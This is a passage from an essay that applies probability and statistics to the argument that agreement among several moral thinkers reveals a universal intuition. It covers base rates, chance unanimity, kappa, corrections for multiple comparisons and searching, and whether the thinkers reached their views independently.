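Unanimity on an issue with five live positions is therefore much harder to attribute to chance than unanimity on a yes/no issue. This gives an advocate a reason to divide issues finely, but also lets them cheat by adding positions that nobody holds. Suppose the list of positions on promises starts with "keep them" and "break them when convenient", and the advocate adds three that nobody has ever held, such as "keep them only on feast days". If the advocate treats all five as equally likely, $q$ falls from 1/16 to 1/625,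 though no thinker has changed an opinion. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) describes the same flaw in an old measure of agreement called S, which assumes that all categories are equally likely, so adding categories no one will use improves the score. Using real base rates avoids this problem, because a position that nobody holds adds zero to $q$.

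Adding thinkers also makes accidental unanimity less likely, but how much depends on how opinion is split. If opinion is evenly divided on each of fifty yes/no issues, ten thinkers have only a 9 per cent chance of being unanimous on at least one. If the split is 90/10, they would still be unanimous on about 17 of the fifty. At that split, it takes 27 thinkers to make accidental unanimity on an issue as rare as it is for five thinkers when opinion is evenly divided.

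### Issues with a popular answer

Surveys give some idea of real base rates. Pew Research Center's *Americans especially likely to view fellow citizens as morally bad* (2026) asked more than 30,000 people in 25 countries about nine kinds of behaviour. Respondents could call each one morally unacceptable, morally acceptable or not a moral issue. If "unacceptable" counts as one position and everything else as the other, Americans split 90/10 on married people having affairs and 8/92 on contraception, but almost evenly on pornography (52 per cent "unacceptable") and abortion (47 per cent).

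When base rates differ between issues, the expected number of unanimous issues is the sum of the separate values of $q$. Five Americans picked at random should be unanimous on about 2.6 of the nine behaviours, mostly because of contraception, affairs and alcohol. Assuming an even split on every behaviour would give only 0.6. Averaging the nine base rates and applying the formula once would also give too low a figure, 1.0, because $q$ rises steeply as opinion becomes lopsided and the average hides the lopsided issues.

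If the thinkers come from different populations, each needs a separate base rate. The share of adults who condemn affairs is 90 per cent in the United States, 92 per cent in Indonesia, 55 per cent in Germany, 53 per cent in France and 83 per cent in Nigeria. If one adult is chosen at random from each country, the chance that all five agree about affairs is the product of these rates plus the much smaller chance that none of the five condemns them, which comes to about 20 per cent. The same calculation gives about 0.35 per cent for homosexuality, which 96 per cent of Nigerians and 5 per cent of Germans call morally unacceptable. Agreement among five such people would be surprising on homosexuality but not on affairs.

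An answer's popularity also limits how strongly unanimity can support a shared intuition. Suppose the alternative explanation is that each thinker independently says yes at the base rate. If that rate is 90 per cent, the probability that five thinkers all say yes is 0.59. No hypothesis can give that result a probability above 1, so the likelihood ratio in favour of a shared intuition cannot exceed 1/0.59, or about 1.7. Someone who began by giving the intuition a 20 per cent chance could move to 30 per cent at most. With a base rate of 50 per cent, the maximum ratio is 32, and the same person could reach at most 89 per cent, provided that the issue was chosen before anyone looked at the answers.

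Agreement on popular judgements can still be evidence of human nature. Suppose that human beings do have an intuition against infidelity, and that this is why 90 per cent of Americans condemn affairs. Putting 0.9 into the formula then counts agreement that the intuition produced as agreement by chance. The calculation tests only whether the five thinkers agree more than five random members of their population would. It doesn't explain why the population holds the views it does, so a base rate taken from a survey is not a neutral baseline for judging a claim about universals.

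Going back to 50/50 does not solve the problem, because people without a shared intuition might not split evenly. Laws, churches and self-interest could lead 90 per cent of them to the same judgement. It is better to treat the base rates themselves as evidence. In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 77 per cent of adults condemned affairs, with national figures ranging from 53 per cent in France to 92 per cent in Indonesia and Turkey. These figures bear directly on whether the judgement is universal, though they fall well short of near-unanimity and leave out most countries. Once such figures are available, the opinions of five thinkers add very little.

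### Why total disagreement is rare

Two random thinkers disagree on an evenly divided yes/no issue half the time, so they disagree on all of twenty such issues with probability $(1/2)^{20}$, about one in a million. They agree on between six and fourteen of the twenty 96 per cent of the time. People who argue from agreement tend to be struck by the one issue on which their thinkers agree and to treat the disagreements as normal, but on yes/no issues that many disagreements are more surprising than the one agreement.

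Lopsided issues make total disagreement rarer still. If every issue splits 90/10, two thinkers disagree on any one of them only 18 per cent of the time, and on all twenty about once in 800 trillion. Total disagreement becomes more likely when each issue has more possible positions. With five equally likely positions, two thinkers differ on an issue 80 per cent of the time and on all twenty about 1 per cent of the time.

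If two thinkers gave opposite answers to nineteen yes/no questions and the same answer to a twentieth, the nineteen disagreements need explaining more than the agreement does. When thinkers split evenly on every question, the probability that two of them agree on exactly one of twenty by chance is about 1 in 52,000. One thinker may have set out to contradict the other, or someone may have chosen the pair or the questions for contrast.

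### Agreement that nobody can avoid

When three or more thinkers answer a yes/no question, at least two must agree because there are only two possible answers. For larger groups, we can calculate the minimum agreement by counting the pairs who must give the same answer.

Suppose $x$ of $m$ thinkers say yes on an issue and the other $m-x$ say no. The pairs who agree are those inside the yes camp and those inside the no camp:

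$$\frac{x(x-1)}{2} + \frac{(m-x)(m-x-1)}{2}$$

If one camp has $a$ members and the other has $b$, moving a thinker from the first to the second breaks $a-1$ agreements and creates $b$ new ones. The move therefore reduces agreement as long as the first camp is larger by at least two, and agreement is lowest when the camps are as equal as possible. For even $m$ that means $m/2$ thinkers on each side and $m(m-2)/4$ agreeing pairs. There are $m(m-1)/2$ pairs altogether, so the share of pairs that agree is at least

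$$\frac{m(m-2)/4}{m(m-1)/2} = \frac{m-2}{2(m-1)}$$

Every issue on the list has at least this share of agreeing pairs, so the average pair agrees on at least this share of the issues. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) gives the formula and its counterpart for odd $m$, $(m-1)/(2m)$. The paper is about people who label data, but the same counting applies to philosophers.

| Thinkers | Least share of yes/no issues on which the average pair agrees |
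|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 or 4 | 33% |
| 5 or 6 | 40% |
| 10 | 44% |
| 100 | 49% |

If five thinkers are unanimous about promises and split three to two on each of the other forty-nine issues, any two of them still agree on an average of 20.6 of the fifty issues, compared with 25 if they had answered by tossing coins. When five thinkers answer yes/no questions, the average agreement between pairs can't fall below 40 per cent, and chance alone gives 50, so even the most divided group possible is not much more varied than a random one.

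Menzner and Leidner also work out the least possible agreement when the total number of yeses is known. This minimum rises as one answer becomes more popular. Suppose that 225 of the five thinkers' 250 answers are yes. Agreement is lowest if each of the 25 noes falls on a different issue. Even then, the thinkers are unanimous on the other 25 issues, and the average pair agrees on 80 per cent of all 50. Independent answers at the same 90 per cent rate would give 82 per cent, so the popularity of yes forces nearly all the agreement that chance predicts here.

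A closely related result from coding theory, the mathematics of sending messages so that errors can be detected, limits how many thinkers can all differ widely from one another. Engineers represent each message as a string of zeros and ones, and want any two strings to differ in many places so that a few wrong digits will not turn one message into another. In *Binary codes with specified minimum distance* (1960), Morris Plotkin studied how to construct sets of strings in which any two differ in at least a given number of places. The limit on the size of such a set is now called the Plotkin bound. A thinker's answers to a list of yes/no issues form the same kind of string.

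The Plotkin bound follows from the same pair counting. If $x$ thinkers say yes and $m-x$ say no, then $x(m-x)$ pairs disagree, and this is never more than $m^2/4$. As a share of all pairs, that is at most $m/(2(m-1))$. Now let $\delta$ be a share of the list greater than one half, and require every pair to disagree on at least that share. The average pair does so too, which means that $\delta$ cannot exceed $m/(2(m-1))$. Rearranged, this becomes

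$$m \le \frac{2\delta}{2\delta-1}$$

For $\delta = 0.6$ the limit is 1.2/0.2 = 6, so at most six thinkers can all disagree with one another on 60 per cent or more of the issues, however long the list. Ten issues are enough to reach this limit. There are ten ways to divide six people into two camps of three, and if each division is the pattern of answers on one issue, every pair disagrees on exactly six of the ten. No three thinkers can all disagree with one another on more than two-thirds of the issues.

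Guruswami and Birnbaum (2006), in *Bounds on Codes*, prove the bound in another way that helps explain it. They turn each string into an arrow of fixed length, so that two strings that differ in more than half their places become arrows more than a right angle apart. Only a few arrows can all point that far from one another. If strings may also differ in exactly half their places, the limit is much higher, at twice the length of the list, or 100 thinkers for fifty issues.

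Whether the thinkers can have very different worldviews depends partly on how many positions each issue allows. If five thinkers answer yes/no questions, at least four of the ten pairs agree on each question, so the pairs cannot all disagree on more than 60 per cent of the list. It is therefore false that every pair disagrees about almost everything. This holds however someone rewrites the list, so it avoids the problem that Watanabe's theorem raises. If each issue allows five or more positions, the thinkers can all take different ones, and then no pair agrees on anything. But once a reader sorts those positions into "for" and "against", at least four of the ten pairs again agree on each issue.

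### Cohen's kappa

Researchers in medicine, psychology and linguistics often have two people classify the same cases, and they long ago needed a way to allow for chance agreement. The most common measure is kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960. If $A_o$ is the share of cases on which the two people agree and $A_e$ is the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

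The top of the fraction is the agreement beyond chance, and the bottom is the most agreement beyond chance that was possible. Kappa is therefore 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it equals what chance would produce. An example in the University of York notes is a survey in which 94 Derbyshire schoolchildren said whether they had ever smoked, once on a questionnaire and once in an interview. The two answers matched for 91.5 per cent of the children. Chance would have produced 57.2 per cent, so kappa is 0.80.

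In another example from the notes, Observer A says no to 80 of 100 cases and Observer C says no to all of them. They agree on 80 per cent, but kappa is 0, because C would have given the same answers without looking at the cases. Likewise, a preacher who condemns everything will often agree with any strict moralist, but their agreement is no evidence of whether they see particular acts alike.

Kappa subtracts chance agreement, while the unanimity formula predicts how often a whole group will agree by chance. Both depend on how "chance" is defined. According to Artstein and Poesio, S treats all answers as equally likely, an older measure called pi uses one set of base rates estimated from both people's answers together, and kappa uses a separate set for each person. In their example of 100 utterances with 70 per cent agreement, S is 0.40, pi is 0.34 and kappa is 0.35. The measures can differ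 far more when one answer dominates. In an example where three people labelled sentences for bias and left most labels unused, Menzner and Leidner got 0.23 with a baseline like pi's and 0.90 with a popular alternative. They recommend choosing the baseline before seeing which one gives the most favourable result.

Kappa can also fall to near zero when raw agreement is very high, if the raters give one verdict far more often than the other. For the medical question set *BanTMedQA* (2026), two raters checked pairs of items and each marked 95 per cent of them "agree". They gave the same verdict on 90.4 per cent of the pairs, but two people who said "agree" that often at random would match on 90.5 per cent, so kappa was −0.011. The raters may still have judged every item with care, because a kappa near zero means only that they matched about as often as chance would predict.

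Someone comparing a Stoic with a utilitarian could use kappa across all fifty issues to check how different their worldviews are. But kappa is undefined for the promises column alone if all five thinkers say yes and the base rate comes from their own answers, because $A_o$ and $A_e$ are then both 1 and kappa is zero divided by zero. The base rate has to come from people outside the group. No survey exists for thinkers who died centuries ago, so the best anyone can do is calculate $q$ for several plausible rates. For five thinkers, $q$ ranges from 0.06 if their contemporaries were evenly divided to 0.59 if nine in ten of them thought that promises should be kept.

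## Correcting for the issues and thinkers that were searched

The figure $q$ is a fair measure of luck only for an issue chosen in advance, and the enthusiast chose promises after looking at all fifty columns. The five answers would have been the same if the enthusiast had chosen promises beforehand, but what they support depends on how the issue was chosen.

### One agreement, two likelihood ratios

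Suppose that a universal intuition, where there is one, leads each thinker to the same answer with probability 0.95. All five then give that answer with probability $0.95^5$, or 0.774. Without an intuition, and with opinion evenly divided, they are unanimous with probability 0.0625. If promises were a pre-specified issue, the likelihood ratio would be 0.774/0.0625, or about 12. (This treats five noes as a success too. Someone who had also predicted the yes could claim a ratio of 25.)

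Now suppose a friend says only that the five were unanimous on some issue out of fifty, and offers this as a sign that one of the fifty is a universal. With no universal on the list, some issue would be unanimous 96 per cent of the time. With one, there is no unanimous issue only if the thinkers split on the universal and on all 49 others:

$$\frac{1-(1-0.774)\times(15/16)^{49}}{1-(15/16)^{50}} \approx \frac{0.99}{0.96} \approx 1.03$$

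Someone who gave the claim a 20 per cent chance beforehand should now give it 20.5 per cent.

The enthusiast's actual table is worse than that, because it has exactly one unanimous issue. The probability of this result is 13 per cent if the list contains no universal and only 6 per cent if it contains one, since a real universal would usually add an agreement to the three or so expected by chance. The ratio of the second probability to the first is about 0.48, so the table as a whole is mild evidence that none of the fifty issues is a universal.

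In *Methods for Studying Coincidences* (1989), the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller discussed a famous case of the same confusion. A woman had won the New Jersey lottery twice in four months, and newspapers put the odds at 1 in 17 trillion. That is the chance that a particular person who buys one ticket in each of two lotteries will win both. But the newspapers would have printed the story whoever had won, and many people buy many tickets. Two other statisticians had calculated that the chance of a double winner somewhere in the United States was about 1 in 30 over four months, and better than even over seven years. Diaconis and Mosteller called this effect of many opportunities the law of truly large numbers.

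They also warned that counting near misses makes coincidences more likely. It takes 23 people to have an even chance that two share a birthday, but only 14 if adjacent days count. An advocate counts a near miss when he says that everybody agrees "apart from one eccentric". If opinion is evenly divided, five thinkers are unanimous 1 time in 16, but at least four of them agree 6 times in 16. An advocate who accepts a single dissenter can therefore expect about 19 such agreements in 50 issues by luck.

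### Paying for the search once

The ratio of 1.03 applies when a friend hides the rest of the table. If the enthusiast publishes all fifty columns, each unanimous issue keeps its own ratio of 12, because the probability that five people say yes about promises does not depend on whether anyone also read their views on usury. Bayesian reasoning then accounts for the search through the prior probability.

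Suppose a reader expects about one issue in fifty to be universal and has no idea which. The claim that promises are a universal issue then starts with a 2 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 49. Multiplying those odds by 12 gives roughly 1 to 4, or a 20 per cent chance. The agreement makes the claim about ten times as probable, but it is still probably false.

If the reader had good grounds for singling out promises beforehand, such as studies of how small children react to broken agreements, the prior might be 20 per cent and the result 76 per cent. Those grounds are still valid if someone else has read 49 other columns. But the reader should not raise the prior after seeing promises in the table and remembering that they always seemed likely to be universal, because almost any issue on the list would have prompted a similar memory.

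It is also a mistake to correct for the search twice, by starting from 2 per cent and then dividing the ratio by fifty. This gives a ratio of 0.25 and a final probability of 0.5 per cent, so five people agreeing about promises would make a universal intuition about promises *less* likely than it was before anyone asked them.

Dividing by the number of issues comes from a kind of statistics that uses no priors. It works with the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the observed one. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. For the enthusiast that is 1/16 times 50, or 3.1, and since no probability can exceed 1, the corrected result is no evidence. The Šidák correction, which is exact for independent tests, gives the 96 per cent already calculated.

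A modest number of extra thinkers can offset the correction, even though it looks severe. On an evenly divided issue specified in advance, six unanimous thinkers are enough to bring the p-value below the customary 5 per cent. If the issue was chosen because it showed the strongest agreement of fifty, eleven are needed. The Bayesian calculation gives a broadly similar result, with eleven unanimous thinkers raising the probability that an issue reflects a universal intuition from 2 per cent to 92 per cent.

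Physicists have the same problem when they look for a new particle without knowing its mass, and they call it the look-elsewhere effect. In 2012 the ATLAS experiment at CERN found a bump in its data, now known to be the Higgs boson, with a p-value of about 1.7 in a billion at that mass. Allowing for all the masses at which a bump could have appeared made the p-value about a hundred times larger, which was still tiny. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) describes the two ways to correct for a search. Frequentists, who use no priors, correct the p-value at the end, while Bayesians start by spreading their prior probability over all the places they might look. The paper cites a method from *The look-elsewhere effect from a unified Bayesian and frequentist perspective* (Bayer and Seljak, 2020) that uses the Bayesian correction to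 calculate the frequentist one.

An effect with a low prior probability can remain doubtful even after it passes a Bonferroni test, as an example from philosophy shows. In late 2020, 1,785 philosophers answered between 50 and 100 questions for the PhilPapers Survey. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, checked every pair of questions to see whether the order in which people met them affected the answers. Chance should have produced about one p-value below 1 in 10,000 among the 9,900 comparisons, and they found two. One involved two well-known puzzles, about whether to divert a runaway trolley onto one person to save five and whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop it. Earlier studies had found an order effect there, and Bourget and Chalmers had named it in advance as their main hypothesis. The other, which was a surprise, was that among respondents who took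 a side, 80 per cent said that moral judgements express beliefs if they met that question before one about whether concepts are innate, compared with 61 per cent if they met it afterwards.

The surprising result had a p-value of 4 in a million. Correcting for multiple tests by multiplying by 9,900 raises this to about 0.04, still below the usual 0.05 threshold. Bourget and Chalmers nonetheless leave open whether the result is real. That seems right to me, because nobody had predicted it and the two questions have no obvious connection, which lowers the prior probability that it is real. An agreement that someone finds in a table of moral issues deserves the same caution.

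The number of places that count as "elsewhere" is partly a matter of judgement. Grosso and colleagues note that a graduate student may count only the range of one analysis, while the director of the laboratory could count every analysis at every experiment. The same bump is less significant when more analyses are counted. The enthusiast's search covers at least the fifty issues. It covers more if the enthusiast tried an earlier list and found nothing, and more still if a hundred other enthusiasts compared other thinkers and only this one wrote an essay. No figure is uniquely correct, so Grosso and colleagues ask researchers to state which one they used.

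### Counting the agreements instead of picking one

A reader can avoid choosing an issue altogether by asking whether the table has more unanimous issues than chance predicts. For fifty independent, evenly divided issues, the expected number is 3.1 and the standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, is

$$\sqrt{50 \times \tfrac{1}{16} \times \tfrac{15}{16}} \approx 1.7$$

One unanimous issue is no more than chance would produce. Seven or more would occur by chance in about 3.5 per cent of tables, and twelve or more in about one table in 22,000.

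Finding twelve agreements would also justify a higher prior. Each real universal raises the expected count by 0.71 (0.774 minus the 0.0625 expected by chance), so an excess of nearly nine over chance suggests that something unites these thinkers on about a quarter of the fifty issues. With a prior of 25 per cent, a likelihood ratio of 12 raises the probability for each of the twelve to about 80 per cent. But shared schooling could unite them as easily as shared human nature, and we cannot tell which from the count.

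The excess test will nearly always miss a single universal intuition, because it adds less than one agreement to a count that commonly varies by two. The result also depends on the base rates. If opinion on every issue divides 70/30, the number of unanimous issues expected by chance is 8.5, with a standard deviation of 2.7, so finding twelve is unremarkable.

People are poor at judging such excesses by eye. Grosso and colleagues retell a story from the physicist Luis Alvarez's Nobel lecture about a computer program called GAME, which hid an experimenter's real graph among a hundred it simulated from a smooth curve. The first experimenter to try it picked two of the simulated graphs as significant and dismissed the rest, including his own. Anyone could give the enthusiast the same test by mixing the real table with a hundred generated by coin flips and asking which of them needs a theory of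 human nature to explain it.

### Choosing the thinkers

The enthusiast may also have chosen the five thinkers, which is harder to detect because a reader sees only those in the table. Among any twenty thinkers, at least ten must agree on any yes/no issue, so the enthusiast can always find five who agree. Searching nine thinkers would be enough to guarantee this.

Twenty thinkers offer many possible groups of five. Even if the thinkers split ten to ten over promises, 252 groups all say yes and another 252 all say no. Suppose the thinkers answered the other 49 issues by tossing coins. About 4 per cent of these groups would then be unanimous on none of those issues, so the enthusiast can expect about 21 groups that agree on promises and on nothing else. The same is true of usury, duelling or any other issue on the list, so the enthusiast can produce the striking table with which the argument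 began by choosing which thinkers to include.

The number of possible combinations grows faster than most people expect. Scientific American's *Math Explains Likely Long Shots, Miracles and Winning the Lottery* describes how Bulgaria's sports minister ordered an investigation after a lottery repeated an earlier set of winning numbers. Any two draws could have matched, and $n$ draws contain $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the number of possible matches grows much faster than the number of draws. The number of groups of five grows faster still. Twenty thinkers can form 15,504 different groups of five, and a hundred can form more than 75 million.

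The fifteen thinkers left out can undermine the case for a universal intuition. If such an intuition made each person conform with probability 0.95, a ten–ten split among twenty would occur less than once in 90 million tries, whereas coin tosses would produce one 18 per cent of the time. Anyone making the case should therefore write down a rule for choosing thinkers before reading them, perhaps taking the moralist with the longest entry in each of five named encyclopedias, and should report everyone the rule selects. Even a good rule cannot correct for whose books happened to survive.

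### Choices made while reading

An enthusiast who looks at only one issue and one group of thinkers can still have something to correct for. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) distinguishes fishing, in which a researcher runs many tests and reports the best, from a more innocent procedure, in which the researcher runs a single test but would have run a different, equally reasonable one if the data had come out differently. Gelman and Loken think most researchers follow the second procedure and sincerely believe they have nothing to correct for.

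Their example is a hypothetical study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a mathematics test when its questions are about health care or about the military. An effect only among men would fit the theory, because men might be more ideological, but an effect only among women would fit too, because women might be more sensitive to context. A researcher who sees one of these patterns tests it once and reports it honestly, but would have written just as confidently about several other patterns.

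Reading old books for their views on promises involves at least as many choices about what to count. The enthusiast may exclude foreigners from the claim, or count praise of loyalty as support for keeping promises, only after seeing that a text would otherwise not agree. If a thinker changed his mind, the enthusiast goes by the mature work, but might have preferred the early work as fresher testimony if that had been the favourable one.

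Suppose the enthusiast would have accepted any of three wordings, and the thinkers' answers to them were independent. The chance that the thinkers all agree on at least one wording is then 17.6 per cent instead of 6.25 per cent, so the likelihood ratio is at most 5.7, compared with 12 for a fixed wording. Real wordings overlap, which makes the reduction smaller, but there are usually more than three.

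Gelman and Loken argue that researchers can be criticised for analyses they never carried out, because a p-value is by definition a statement about what would have happened with other data. They acknowledge that such criticism may seem unfair. When the American Statistical Association advised researchers to disclose how many analyses they had run, and which, Gelman (2016) agreed but said this was not enough, because a valid p-value also depends on the analyses they would have run if the data had been different. Nobody can list those reliably afterwards, which is the best argument for fixing the wording, the texts and the treatment of silence in advance.

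In *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem*, Rubin (2017) considers that remedy, known as preregistration, alongside a stricter threshold, sensitivity analyses, and giving up the standard testing framework. A sensitivity analysis repeats the work under other reasonable choices. It suits historical texts because someone who has already read the books can still do it. It could show, for example, that the five thinkers agree about promises only when loyalty counts as promise-keeping, which readers ought to know.

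The cleanest correction is to gather new evidence. Grosso and colleagues recommend using an open-ended search to find candidates, then running a targeted test of each one on independent data. The enthusiast could check what five new thinkers say about promises. Because the predicted answer is already on record, five more yeses would have a likelihood ratio of 25 and raise the probability from 20 to 86 per cent. If any of the five disagreed, it would fall to about 6 per cent.

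### Issues that come in bundles

All these calculations treat the fifty issues as independent of one another. Suppose instead that they form five bundles of ten, and that anyone who says yes to one issue in a bundle says yes to all ten. The expected number of unanimous issues is still 3.1, but they now arrive ten at a time. The chance of any unanimity falls from 96 per cent to 28 per cent:

$$1-\left(\frac{15}{16}\right)^5 \approx 0.28$$

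This partly helps the enthusiast, because learning that at least one issue was unanimous now has a likelihood ratio of about 3 in favour of a universal bundle, up from 1.03. But the standard deviation of the number of unanimous issues also rises, from 1.7 to 5.4, so a number far above average is much weaker evidence than before. Ten or more unanimous issues occur by chance in 28 per cent of tables.

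Real issues lie between these extremes. The effective number of issues is the number of fully independent issues that would carry the same information as the related ones on the list, here five. Geneticists need such a figure because people inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so thousands of tests may amount to far fewer independent ones. They usually start from the correlation between each pair of items and use principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of items that account for most of the variation. Each component has an eigenvalue, roughly the number of items' worth of variation it captures, and the eigenvalues add up to the number of items.

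*A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* gives several ways of turning eigenvalues into an effective number. One older formula uses their variance:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = 1+(n-1)\left(1-\frac{\text{Var}(\lambda)}{n}\right)$$

The five bundles have five eigenvalues of 10 and forty-five of 0, for which this formula gives 41 instead of the correct 5. A later method by Li and Ji counts each eigenvalue of 1 or more as one issue plus its fractional part, and adds smaller eigenvalues unchanged, which gives exactly 5. *Estimating Genome-Wide Significance for Whole-Genome Sequencing Studies* also found that Li and Ji's method agreed well with simulations.

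The PhilPapers Survey provides suitable data. Some of its questions are strongly related. For example, the correlation between believing in God and thinking abortion permissible is −0.65, where 0 means no linear relation and −1 means a perfect negative one. But Bourget and Chalmers found no large clusters of closely related views. In their analysis of 101 variables, the first component explains 12.3 per cent of the variation, the second 8.8 per cent and the third 4.9 per cent, and each component from the seventh on explains less than 1.5 per cent. Applying Li and Ji's rule to these published shares gives an effective number of about 74.

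If fifty moral issues shrank in the same proportion, they would be equivalent to about 37 independent ones, and the chance of unanimous agreement on at least one by accident would fall only from 96 to 91 per cent. This estimate is rough. Bourget and Chalmers filled in missing answers statistically, which can exaggerate correlations, and they warn that the components depend heavily on which questions the survey included. Most of those questions are not about morality, and the respondents are living philosophers who mostly work in one tradition. Anyone with the individual answers could instead draw five respondents at random thousands of times and count how often they all agree on the moral questions. This would account for both uneven base rates and bundled issues.

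### What an honest report lists

A reader can make these corrections only if the enthusiast supplies the necessary information. The enthusiast should list every issue searched, and say where the list came from and whether it was drawn up before the thinkers were read. They should name every thinker considered, including those dropped, and give the rule for choosing them. They should also state the base rates they assumed, the other wordings and readings they tried or would have accepted, and any overlap between issues.

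It should also give the split on every issue, because disagreements are evidence too. The table assumes even base rates and an intuition that makes each thinker conform with probability 0.95.

| Split among five thinkers | Expected by chance in fifty issues | Likelihood ratio for a universal intuition on that issue |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 3.1 | 12 |
| 4–1 | 15.6 | 0.65 |
| 3–2 | 31.3 | 0.04 |

A three–two split nearly rules out an intuition of that strength, but a four–one split barely counts against one. If the enthusiast's other 49 issues divide into seventeen four–one splits and thirty-two three–two splits, the whole table looks much like the result of coin tosses. Even so, a universal intuition would remain almost as plausible as it was at the start on the seventeen four–one issues, none of which the essay about promises mentions.

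## Checking whether the thinkers reached the view independently

The likelihood ratio of 12 for five unanimous thinkers comes from multiplying five separate probabilities. This is valid only if the thinkers are independent, in a sense that is easy to confuse with a stricter one.

### Independence once the hypothesis is fixed

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a universal intuition in favour of keeping promises exists. If it exists, each thinker endorses keeping promises with probability 0.95, and if it does not, with probability 0.5. Before reading either a Stoic or a utilitarian, the reader should expect each to endorse it with probability 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.59. Once the Stoic has endorsed it, the probability for the utilitarian rises to 0.64, because the Stoic's answer makes it more likely that the intuition exists. Their answers are therefore correlated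 overall, even if they lived a thousand years apart and neither had heard of the other.

Now suppose the reader learns for certain that the intuition exists. The utilitarian will say yes with probability 0.95, whatever the Stoic said. If the reader learns instead that there is no such intuition, the probability is 0.5, again whatever the Stoic said. Philosophers call this conditional independence. Writing $H$ for the hypothesis, it requires

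$$P(B \text{ yes} \mid A \text{ yes}, H) = P(B \text{ yes} \mid H)$$

and the same equation with not-$H$ in place of $H$. Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, explains why theorists settled on this condition. Two procedures designed to detect the same fact ought to produce matching results, so nobody could sensibly demand that their results be unrelated.

When both equations hold, each yes multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. Five yeses give the earlier ratio of 25, or 12 if five noes would also have counted as agreement. The equation for not-$H$ is usually the one that fails, because thinkers can agree for reasons unrelated to an intuition.

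### Gurus, advisers and traditions

In *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. To find what a follower's yes adds to the guru's, we multiply the guru's likelihood ratio by

$$\frac{P(\text{follower yes} \mid \text{guru yes}, H)}{P(\text{follower yes} \mid \text{guru yes}, \text{not-}H)}$$

A blind follower always agrees, so this fraction is 1/1 and the second yes adds no evidence. The same is true of a follower who repeats the guru's opinion only 80 per cent of the time, if he does so equally often whether or not $H$ is true, because the fraction is then 0.8/0.8. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. In his version, $H$ is the claim that the guru's belief is true, but the algebra is the same when $H$ is the claim that a universal intuition exists.

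Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind this argument does not always hold. It could fail, for example, when people choose their own guru. Someone who listened to ten gurus and stayed with the one who said that promises bind has shown something about his own inclinations, even if he now repeats that guru word for word. His agreement would not show this if his parents had chosen the guru for him.

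Goldman thinks a follower's agreement counts if the follower reached it in a way that could have led to disagreement. The follower might have worked the question out alone, or listened to the guru's reasons, thought of objections the guru had missed, and answered them. According to *The Wisdom of the Crowd*, a research proposal from Uppsala University, the political philosopher David Estlund similarly holds that people lose their independence when they defer to others, but need not lose it when they communicate.

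Agreement reached by either of Goldman's routes is good evidence that a belief is true, but agreement reached by the second is much weaker evidence that a judgement is universal. If a Stoic's argument persuaded a utilitarian, the utilitarian's agreement is evidence that the argument is persuasive, and people can be argued into views that hardly anyone finds intuitive. Someone looking for a universal intuition therefore has to be stricter about influence than someone asking whether a belief is true.

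Pressure within a group can also produce agreement, even without a guru. Norwegian and Swedish governments appoint expert commissions, which often report a consensus. *The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright, 2024) points out that the wish to present a consensus can pressure members to go along with the others. Church councils and philosophical schools presumably put similar pressure on their members. *How to disagree about how to disagree* (Elga, 2010) gives the general rule that an extra adviser should change our view only to the extent that we consider that adviser independent of those we have already heard. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Elga accepts that the opinions of 99 equally good judges should outweigh one's own, but only if the judges have assessed the question independently.

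The earlier paper also suggests why the advisers people choose tend to agree. In its example, Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of politics. Ann does not regard Beth as an equally good judge of abortion, because she thinks Beth is wrong about souls, about treating terminally ill infants and about rights. For the same reason, the people we count as our equals on a controversial question mostly share our views already. An enthusiast choosing "five serious moral thinkers" may also be selecting people who share the enthusiast's views.

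Influence can also last for centuries within a tradition. The Stoic Panaetius wrote a treatise on duty, which the Roman statesman Cicero used as his main model for *On Duties*. Ambrose, a fourth-century bishop, modelled a book for clergy on Cicero's, and the Dutch jurist Grotius cited Cicero freely in the seventeenth century. If Cicero, Ambrose and Grotius agree on a moral question, they may not have reached the view independently, even though their worldviews seem very different.

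It seems safer not to presume that moral thinkers reached a view independently just because no one has found a link between them. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, we may treat one expert's opinion as irrelevant to another's. Goldman rejected this because people who work in the same field have so often been influenced by some third person.

### The books that survived and the people who wrote them

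Authors who never influenced one another can still appear to agree because later readers preserved only some of their works. Suppose there was no intuition, and half of ancient moralists endorsed a view about promises while half rejected it. Suppose also that scribes preserved the works of 40 per cent of those who endorsed it but only 10 per cent of those who rejected it. Four in five surviving authors would then endorse the view, and five of them would be unanimous with probability $0.8^5 + 0.2^5$, or 0.33, compared with 0.0625 without selective preservation. If the intuition did exist, the same selection would raise the probability of unanimity from 0.77 to 0.94, so the likelihood ratio would be about 2.9.

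The best evidence of selection by scribes comes from writing they did not choose to keep, such as papyri from rubbish heaps or passages that an opponent quoted in order to refute them. Looking for contact between the five thinkers would not reveal the selection, because they had no contact. Adding more surviving authors would not reveal it either, because their works went through the same selection.

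Even a complete library would leave out most people. Famous thinkers are overwhelmingly literate, male and from the upper ranks of their societies. A man who lends money and lets land has reasons to want promises kept that his tenants may not share. Suppose literate, upper-rank men are one person in a hundred, and 95 per cent of them accept a moral judgement that only half of everyone else accepts. Five of these men, chosen at random and judging independently, will all accept it 77 per cent of the time. Their agreement would make the judgement look universal, although barely over 50 per cent of the whole population accepts it.

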